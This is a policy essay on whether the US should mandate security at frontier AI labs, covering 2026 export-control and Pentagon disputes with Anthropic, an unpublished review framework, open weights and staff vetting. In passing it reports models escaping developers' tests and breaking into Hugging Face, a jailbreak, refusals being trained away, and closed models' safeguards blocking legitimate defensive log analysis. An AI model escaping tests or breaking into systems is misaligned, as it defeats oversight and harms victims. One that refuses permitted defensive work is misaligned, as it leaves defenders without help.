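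Vetting would give officials influence over whom a lab employs, and they have abused vetting before. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department threw out that decision in 2022 because the process was unfair. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked.

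Those cases are the closest precedents because they involve powers meant to protect secrets. The main disputes of 2026 involve AI labs directly but mostly concern powers meant for other purposes.

### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei at Anthropic. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the letter required a licence to provide Mythos 5 or its publicly available version, Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, after 18 days.

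The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The rules make sense for a blueprint, which the foreigner could copy or remember, but it is less clear that they cover a chatbot, since someone who types a question into a model on an American server never receives the software. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive.

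Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter did not specify the security concern. Rasser reports that Amazon's researchers had apparently found a jailbreak, a way past the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. The letter followed within about a day. If the jailbreak worked, officials had good reason to worry about models with advanced hacking abilities. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, allows that the action may have been legitimate. But it is still unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claim before the government acted on it.

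The suspension ended through negotiation. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff from the Commerce Department's AI centre joined the talks. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic had to explain over many rounds how its classifiers, separate systems that screen for dangerous requests, made Fable 5 refuse them. Rasser's main complaint is that officials had no standard process for testing such a claim or for choosing a milder remedy than a worldwide ban.

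This episode was mostly about who could use a model, and nobody accused Anthropic of letting someone steal one. The rule did involve security where it affected Anthropic's foreign employees, because keeping staff away from a model is a security measure. The deemed-export rules also fit an engineer who can read the weights much better than they fit a customer. The government used existing powers, so blocking a lab-security mandate would not prevent a repeat. But the episode shows that officials will use a broad power overnight and give few reasons, which is relevant to whether they should be given another.

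### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, but the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

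The government argues that a commander cannot rely on a supplier who might refuse to help halfway through an operation. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says this risk exists even if the supplier never intends sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The Pentagon had some evidence of the risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

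Those are good reasons to buy a different model, but weaker reasons for the designation Hegseth made, because it also let the government stop its contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and courts have ruled differently on the designations he made under them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The majority held that FASCSA does not require a hostile motive and rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. The dissenting judge thought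 it did require malicious intent.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before formally making it, and argued that he found his reasons afterwards (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings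 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is about purchasing, and nobody claimed that Anthropic guarded its weights badly. Congress passed FASCSA as a security measure when it was worried about foreign suppliers such as Kaspersky and Huawei. But the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, which is true of almost any company that supplies an AI model. A lab-security law with an equally loose definition of risk could be applied just as broadly.

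### The unpublished framework

In early August the administration finished the framework for reviewing frontier models that Trump's June order had called for. Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that officials had briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would not be public. In October Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. He asked which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops a lab from sharing a model with a foreign government.

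The framework's stated purpose is to deal with dangers such as newly discovered software flaws before a model's release, without burdensome regulation (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not tell Semafor why it was keeping the document private. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, partly defends the secrecy on the grounds that labs could train their models to game public tests. That is a reason to hide the test questions, but not to stop labs from reading who makes the decision, what follows from it and how to challenge it.

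The best evidence for calling this licensing comes from June. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which seems likely. But the request came more than a month before officials finished the framework, so it is evidence of informal pressure, not of what the framework requires. The real test would be a lab refusing to take part, and there is still no public case of that.

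Both the left and free-market groups make this complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, warns that officials who can block a lab's revenue can demand concessions, which may start with safety and later extend to what the model is allowed to say. Conner imagines officials giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's. These are possibilities, and neither source shows that officials have acted on them.

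The framework covers model releases, so it is only indirect evidence about lab security. But NSPM-11, the June memorandum, offers labs help with security on a similarly voluntary basis. Tillipman notes that the same memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies. A lab that turned down government vetting might reasonably wonder whether officials would hold that against it, though there is no public sign so far that they would.

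### Leicht on state control, and Forethought on a single project

Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that much tighter state control of AI is coming and that its opponents should plan for it. Officials will keep asking labs how they can be sure that nobody will jailbreak a model, distil it or steal it from a badly guarded data centre. An honest lab can only say that this is unlikely or would take time, and Leicht thinks no intelligence official will accept that.

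Leicht also thinks the US government can take control of frontier AI. It failed to control encryption software in the 1990s because the software spread too easily, but frontier AI depends on chips, large data centres and huge investments. A state that controlled the best models could use them to watch everyone else's AI development, so its control might last. He would therefore divide the power before it becomes concentrated, splitting it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside parties.

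The prediction is the weakest part of this argument. The June controls lasted 18 days. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and Washington cannot recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. The new framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Leicht replies that officials often reverse part of a measure, but some of it usually stays in place. OpenAI's limited launch, which came while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, supports him. His advice is good even if he is only partly right, because a power is easier to divide before one office has it.

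Power would be most concentrated if the government merged the labs into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The research organisation Forethought concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that this would probably be a mistake, mainly because of that concentration. While several labs compete, customers can go elsewhere and no single group controls all the most capable models. The leaders of a single project, and any official who controlled them, would face much weaker checks.

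Forethought found it uncertain whether merging the labs into a single project would improve security, which is the usual argument for merging them. A single project would have fewer sites to defend and could expect more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, and a rival state might attack it sooner and harder. The government could give much of the same help to separate labs, which is roughly what supporters of partnership propose.

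Nevo's government-owned data centres fall somewhere in between. The labs would stay separate companies, but if only those buildings could protect a model at SL5, the government could decide which companies got in. Much would depend on the lease, which would need to give each lab the right to move its weights elsewhere and state that owning the building gave the government no right to run the models inside.

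### Whether a statute restrains officials more than a partnership does

People who distrust the government often prefer partnership to a mandate because a lab can refuse. OpenAI could have refused in June but didn't, and there was no order for anyone to appeal against. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that voluntary arrangements suit an administration that wants discretion, because it can avoid the usual rulemaking procedures and, as far as possible, the courts. A compulsory permit would need authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block one that lacked it.

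Presidents can also pressure companies without any relevant legal power. No statute gives a president a say in who runs Nvidia, for example. But Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors to bring back the chief executive who had just resigned, and that the board reinstated him.

However, the government cited statutes in both of its disputes with Anthropic, so a statute is not enough by itself to keep the government to security. That depends on whether a company can read the rules beforehand and get a court to enforce them.

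| Instrument | Rules the company could read beforehand | How far a court can check officials |
|---|---|---|
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | There was no order to challenge |
| Unpublished framework | Only if officials shared them | The June order creates no enforceable rights |
| Export-control letter | General export rules, which may not cover hosted models | Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from ordinary judicial review, though some challenges remain possible |
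| Supply-chain designation | A broad statutory definition of risk | Courts reviewed both designations and upheld one |
| A carefully drafted lab-security law | Published security requirements | A full appeal, with power to suspend an order in the meantime |

The law in the last row, which nobody has passed, would restrain officials better than anything in the other rows, but only if Congress wrote it to do so.

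The Constitution sets some limits on informal pressure too. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the officials dislike. A lab would still have to sue an important customer and prove that a polite request implied a threat. Tillipman observes that government contractors fight over terms, sometimes in court, but rarely stop selling to the government.

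Requiring a licence to release models would also raise a free-speech problem. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and struck down the export licensing rules for it, partly because they set no firm deadline and gave the courts no role. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists expressive software and machine speech among the questions that laws to constrain AI development would raise. Rules about locks, networks and staff access don't stop anyone from publishing, so a narrow security law should be easier to defend than a release licence.

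Distrust of government doesn't by itself favour partnership. Someone who fears both theft and government overreach has reason to prefer a narrow statute to a partnership whose terms outsiders can't read. Someone who doubts that Congress would write a narrow statute may prefer laissez-faire, but rejecting a mandate leaves the government's export and procurement powers in place, and officials have already used both against a lab.

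### Safeguards and what they leave exposed

The first safeguard is a narrow purpose. A law could let inspectors require better protection against theft and sabotage but forbid them to set conditions on a lab's customers, prices or published models. A bill from senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand comes close to this. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would make the Pentagon's largest AI contractors report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of weights, and notify the department of acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill would require disclosure but give no new power over releases. Gottheimer's bill for compulsory NSA reviews is much broader. According to MeriTalk, it would generally require a lab to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

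Even the narrow bill would send details of a lab's security to the defence secretary, whose department is in court with one of the leading labs. An official could also enforce a narrow rule only against a lab he disliked. Congress could make this harder by requiring the regulator to report, at least to congressional committees, how it had treated similar weaknesses at different labs. A new law would not restrain the government's existing powers unless Congress amended those too, for example by specifying whether the export rules cover a foreigner's use of a model on an American server.

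Expiry dates can apply to the law itself or to each order under it. A law that expires makes Congress review the evidence again, but renewal can become routine. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to allow surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 despite repeated evidence of misuse. Time limits on emergency orders would probably help more, but they have to be short, since a 30-day limit would not have helped Anthropic in June.

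The usefulness of a right of appeal depends on how quickly a court can act. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the March designation, and in April it declined to suspend the designation in the meantime (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). The California court temporarily blocked the parallel designation long before its final ruling. A lab-security law should therefore say when a judge may suspend an order, because a lab that wins after six months may find that its model has lost most of its value. Court appeals would help least with vetting, because *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) left decisions about clearances largely to the executive. A researcher whom officials wrongly excluded would need a separate appeals panel.

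Dividing the work among agencies makes it harder for one office to set a rule, judge a lab and punish it. Tillipman would have the Commerce Department's AI centre publish the standards, the NSA add classified threat details, and accredited outsiders do much of the testing. The same division could work for data-centre inspections. But both agencies answer to the president, which weakens the separation. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that administration officials had told the Commerce centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The government would find it harder to silence outside assessors, but they may depend on the labs. Each company that signed the September accord will hire its own auditor, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadline as 31 December.

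Congress is the most independent of the bodies that Leicht would involve, and Conner proposes letting it override restrictions on a model. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. A better rule would end an emergency order against a lab after a short period, such as two weeks, unless Congress voted to extend it. The president would then need a majority in Congress to keep the order, rather than just over a third of one chamber to sustain a veto.

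## What openness is worth and what security would take from it

People who object to a mandate often say it would take away American AI's openness. They may mean published weights, published research, or the free movement of people and ideas among labs. Most security measures affect only one of these, and some affect none.

| Security measure | Published weights | Published research | Movement of people and ideas |
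|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Guarded rooms and isolated networks for weights | No effect | No effect | Slower work for the few who handle the weights |
| Secrecy for training methods | No direct effect | Fewer papers, with less in them | Less talk between teams and between labs |
| Government vetting | No effect | No effect | Delays and exclusions, mostly for foreign staff |
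| A ban on releasing models, or a licence to do so | Fewer or later releases | No effect, unless the law also covers methods | No effect |

A lab can guard a model closely for months and then post its weights online, so protecting an unreleased model doesn't limit open weights unless the law also forbids release. Arnold's secrecy rules would forbid the release of any model above his lowest tier, while the Banks and Gillibrand bill would not forbid any releases.

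Developers who intend to publish their models need security too. An intruder could plant a backdoor just before release that ends up in every copy people download, and a thief who takes a model early can use it before the developer has finished checking it for dangers.

### What open weights are good for

The best-documented benefit of openness is lower prices. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported on why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token (a word or part of one), according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Prices collected by R&D World (2026) in June are consistent with this. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about $0.44 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, about 11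 and 34 times as much. A weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to do the same job, which would make the real saving smaller.

OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to different models, sent 60% of its American traffic in August to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Its customers shop around, so the figure probably overstates these models' share of the whole market. But it leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, and the committees warn that it could drastically understate use for that reason.

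Companies also value being able to change the model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on top of one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Academics want access to the model itself too, because they can't study its inner workings by reading its answers.

An open model helped defenders in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face first asked closed frontier models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual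 days, and no sensitive data left the company.

This is one case, told by a company whose business depends on open models. A closed lab could have helped if it had already verified Hugging Face as a defender. Anthropic had done this for about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, which gave them its restricted Mythos model. R&D World reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Defenders can evidently gain a lot from an unpublished model, but only if the developer has approved them.

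### Relying on Chinese models

The Atlantic Council reported in July that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 had come from Chinese labs. Supporters of American open weights use this to argue that if American labs stop publishing them, the world will build on China's models instead. Just Security argued in August that shutting down American open-weight development would be the wrong response, since it probably could not slow China.

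The House chairmen compare the situation to Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment American carriers bought for years and then had to remove at public expense. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) makes the same comparison and describes the strategy as giving away the weights and selling the services around them.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A software company can change models far more easily than a carrier can replace antennas on its towers, and the supplier cannot switch off a model that the customer has downloaded. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. The chairmen also warn of risks that ordinary security tests might miss, but Uren calls this warning "a bit handwavy" because the same is true of any AI system.

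American companies that depend on Chinese open models also face the risk that China could stop publishing them. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reported in October that Beijing had drafted export controls on its most advanced models. The thresholds include 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. If Beijing adopts and enforces such rules, American companies could lose their supply of new models. A stolen American model would also keep its value for longer, because fewer comparable ones would be free to download.

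### What release gives away

The central problem, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), is that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards. A closed developer can screen requests with a classifier, but someone who runs a model on his own computer can leave the classifier out. The developer can also train the model to refuse, but a user with some skill can train the refusals away. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found this quick and easy. Leicht therefore argues that the approach that persuaded officials to allow Fable 5 back can never work for an open model.

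More than 200 companies and organisations acknowledged in Microsoft's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that modified versions of open-weight models are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders still need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

There is more evidence that people can misuse open models than that they have done so on a large scale. The most striking AI break-ins of 2026 involved closed models that escaped their developers' tests. Leicht, who wants more security, admits this but doesn't treat it as an argument for release, because until now only a few closed labs have had models dangerous enough to cause such incidents. Open models are only months behind, so that explanation will soon stop applying. If open models are as capable as today's closed ones by the end of 2027 and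 serious attacks have not increased, the case for restricting release will look much weaker.

### US policy on open weights

Washington has mostly encouraged American open weights and tried to keep Chinese ones out of government. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

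Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models and let developers decide whether to release them. That policy has survived the turn towards security in 2026. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the administration told AI companies in August that its new testing framework would exempt open models made by American firms.

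The exemption is odd because officials want to test closed models but not open ones, which can't be withdrawn after release as closed ones can. This matters little while American open models are well behind the best closed ones, but the exemption would be hard to defend if an American company published an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.

Officials have been tougher on Chinese models. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. A Department of Homeland Security order that became public in October excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House chairmen recommend going further by keeping all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions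 in critical infrastructure.

They also recommend a national programme to build American alternatives, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Open developers could then distil closed models with permission, though OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist this. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

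None of these measures stops an American lab from publishing its weights, but the industry still worries about a ban. Uren relays an Axios report in which a source close to the administration said that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. That claim comes from one anonymous source, but Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that a software trade group asked Congress on 2 December to preserve access to such models.

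Export controls would be a poor way to impose a ban. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints. The June controls on Anthropic also gave its competitors a selling point. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. Z.ai must have started building the model before the controls, but it could have tailored its marketing to them.

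### Meta and the other developers

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has changed his position twice. In 2024 he was the best-known advocate of open weights. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as models approached superintelligence, Fortune (2025) reported. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. Reuters noted that Muse Glimmer is smaller than the leading models and runs on a computer with a single graphics card, but Zuckerberg promised larger models soon.

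The company is therefore more cautious in practice than its slogans suggest. Like OpenAI and Google, it publishes some models and keeps others. OpenAI and Google sell their best models only as closed services, but both signed the July letter, along with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. Anthropic is not among the signatories. The signatories asked Congress to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but they did not object in the letter to a rule requiring labs to guard their unreleased models.

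### Papers and methods

A mandate that protected training methods would lead labs to publish less research, but they already withhold much of it for commercial reasons. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers for six months. The frontier labs now publish mostly work on safety and evaluation, which a security law could exempt.

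The best evidence on how secrecy harms research comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept inventions out of view, as officials intended, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. Secrecy may harm AI research more, because people build on new methods within weeks. But it may also do less harm, because so much of the research now happens inside a few companies that would still share ideas internally.

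### Foreign-born staff and vetting

AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. The figure comes from MacroPolo, a research group that looked at who wrote the papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It covers researchers worldwide, grouped by the country of their first degree. Among those working at American institutions, MacroPolo found that 38% had a first degree from China and 37% from the United States. Neither figure is specific to the frontier labs, which don't publish their own. But when Zuckerberg introduced 11 recruits to Meta's superintelligence team in 2025, the New York Times found that all were immigrants and seven were born in China.

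Requiring everyone at a lab to hold a government clearance would therefore be ruinous, since clearances normally require citizenship. A narrower rule would do far less damage. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would apply only to small groups who work directly with the most sensitive parts of frontier models. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 100 need to read the weights, and half of each group are foreign citizens. A citizens-only rule would exclude 1,000 people if it covered all the technical staff, but about 50 if it covered only those who read the weights, and the lab could give those 50 other work.

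Protecting methods is harder on staff than protecting weights, because most researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs. A legislator who wants to keep foreign talent should start by protecting the weights.

No published study seems to measure how vetting or compartmentalisation affects an AI lab, so the evidence again comes from elsewhere. At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman ran a group of young technicians who finished three problems in nine months without knowing what their calculations were for. After their superiors told them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman credited their new enthusiasm and the better methods they invented. This is a single anecdote, but the mechanism would apply to any engineer whose employer hides the purpose of the work.

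Studies of American universities suggest that suspicion itself can do harm. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health investigated scientists with undisclosed foreign ties. Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that American scientists with Chinese collaborators then became less productive than those with collaborators elsewhere, especially when influential papers counted for more. In a survey of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. An association that had criticised the investigations ran the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Vetting before employment is also gentler than a criminal inquiry, so it may do less harm.

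The worst outcome is that the person goes to work for a rival. In 1950 American officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

### The argument that secrecy mainly hurts friends

When the investor Vinod Khosla asked whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied in March 2024 that Chinese spies could get into American AI labs by bribing the cleaners to plug in USB devices. He assumed that the labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reports that Andreessen then called every part of the scenario absurd, because AI "isn't nukes, it's math" and the government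 should not nationalise AI companies.

Andreessen also argued that hiding source code had turned out to be bad security, and that open code is safer because more people look for its flaws. The economist Tyler Cowen quotes him in *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (2024).

Zuckerberg added in an open letter that July that adversaries are good at espionage, and that most technology companies are not organised to stop them from stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive. He argued that closing models would therefore leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's rivals, while start-ups and universities went without.

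People who want a mandate start from the same premise. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world and concluded that the country must lock down the labs. Khosla agreed with Andreessen that the labs needed better security and wrote that national cyber protection should be "given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI.

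Both sides believe that spies can easily get into AI labs, so their disagreement depends on other assumptions. Aschenbrenner has to assume that better security would delay a theft long enough to matter. Andreessen and Zuckerberg have to assume that it would not, and that a published model helps defenders more than attackers.

Andreessen's comparison with source code does not support his conclusion. Publishing a lock's design can improve the lock without giving away what is in the safe, but an AI model's weights are the very thing that security is meant to protect.

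China having a model also doesn't mean that everyone else may as well have it. A state that steals a model has little reason to share it with ransomware gangs or smaller hostile states, while a lab that publishes one gives it to all of them. Release would therefore add attackers even if Andreessen was right about the nightly downloads.

### What later evidence has done to both assumptions

The claim that security can't delay a theft for long enough to be useful is weaker than it was in 2024, because guarded rooms and strict limits on outbound data could add weeks or months, and Anthropic has begun to use such limits. Nobody outside the labs has shown that these defences work against a state.

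The persistent gap between American and Chinese models is also weak evidence against the claim of nightly downloads. If Chinese developers had received every American secret for two years, we might expect them to have caught up. But a shortage of chips could hold them back anyway, and an intelligence service might keep stolen models to itself.

The gap also limits the mandate camp's case, since security can't delay a rival by more than the time it would need to catch up on its own. Sharma reports that independent measures put Moonshot's Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier in July. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed large-scale distillation, which better protection for weights would not have stopped. Dean Ball doubted that distillation could account for the model's performance, even though his employer, OpenAI, would gain from that explanation. If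 Ball is right, Chinese labs are improving largely through their own work, and locking down American labs would delay them less than Aschenbrenner hoped.

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies would keep criminals in check because they had more computing power. AISI's results this December make that doubtful, because attacks that used little computing power succeeded on its hardest range, and because defenders have to find and close every way in.

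Defenders have nevertheless gained a great deal from powerful models, as Glasswing showed. In July the developers of Linux disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and Uren thinks AI tools probably found them. But each flaw has to be repaired, and millions of users have to install the repair. Until they do, an attacker with the same model can exploit the flaw. Glasswing's partners benefited partly because Anthropic had kept the model from everyone else. Who gains more therefore seems to depend on who gets the model first and how long they have it before others do, which neither side of the 2024 argument made much of.

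### Choosing when to release

The evidence on timing supports the view that openness and lab security are compatible, provided the lab decides when to publish. A lab could give a new model to trusted defenders, sell access to it as a closed service once they had repaired the worst flaws, and publish the weights when the remaining risk was acceptable. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes that a model's assessed risk should determine how openly its developer releases it. Such a plan needs good security, because if someone steals the weights during the first stage, the lab loses control over when they become public, as Meta did when LLaMA leaked.

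Some people will reject the reply. Arnold would never let a lab publish a dangerous model. Zuckerberg's 2026 argument is less about spies than about power. He wrote that the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" seems "inherently problematic", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Someone who agrees with him will dislike the months when only a few companies and their chosen partners have the best models, however well the companies guard them.

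Competition could also disrupt the schedule. If a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model while an American one is still waiting for defenders to finish their repairs, the wait protects nobody and the American lab loses its users. A company that expects this may publish too early.

A law could require labs to protect a model until they published it and still let them decide whether and when to publish. Supporters of open weights would give up very little under such a law. Supporters of open research and foreign hiring might give up more, depending on how many people had to be vetted and whether the law covered methods as well as weights.

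## Whether the burden would fall evenly on competitors

Security takes money and time. Engineers who build defences are not building models, and researchers who have to work in guarded rooms get less done. Competitors' relative positions would hardly change if they all lost the same share of their resources, but some would lose more than others. Which ones depends partly on what the government does.

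The table shows who would pay more in each of four pairs under a mandate that makes labs protect unreleased models but leaves release decisions to them.

| Competitors | Under a mandate | Under a partnership | With no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier labs | The one with weaker security, which has more to fix | The one that accepts help and the restrictions that come with it | The more careful one |
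| A large firm and a small one | The small one, as a share of its budget, unless the law exempts it | The small one, if officials help only the biggest labs | The small one, if it tries to match the large one's security |
| A closed developer and an open one | The closed one | The closed one, though it also gets more of the help | The closed one |
| An American firm and a Chinese one | The American one | The American one, though taxpayers share the cost | The American one, through theft |

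### What security costs

Mitch and colleagues expect a mandate to impose a heavy burden but do not estimate its cost. Nevo estimated that SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. If five labs split only $20 billion, each would pay $4 billion. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so a lab just inside that tier would need 40% of its three-year AI budget for the data centres alone.

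SL3 and SL4 should be much cheaper, but outsiders can't easily estimate by how much. Much of the cost is the loss of other work engineers would have done, as when OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. Only the lab knows what that work was worth, and a lab that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate its value.

A security cost that is the same for every company is hardest on small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a security programme costs $200 million a year. Over three years that would be $600 million, which is 6% of a $10 billion AI budget for the same period and 60% of a $1 billion one. The real gap would be narrower, because a small lab has fewer buildings to guard and fewer staff to vet.

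The closest precedents are FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors, which now include a certification scheme. FedRAMP's slow processing is probably harder on small firms, which may have little other income while they wait. In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that called for a report on how small firms were coping with the Pentagon's scheme (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*).

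A report on the Pentagon's certification rules needs to include the firms that gave up on certification, which a survey of certified contractors would miss. Its readers should also be cautious about estimates from consultants who sell help with certification, since they profit when it looks difficult. Even good figures would apply only loosely to AI, because a contractor that finds the Pentagon's rules too expensive can sell to someone else, while a lab that could not afford a mandate would have to stop building frontier models.

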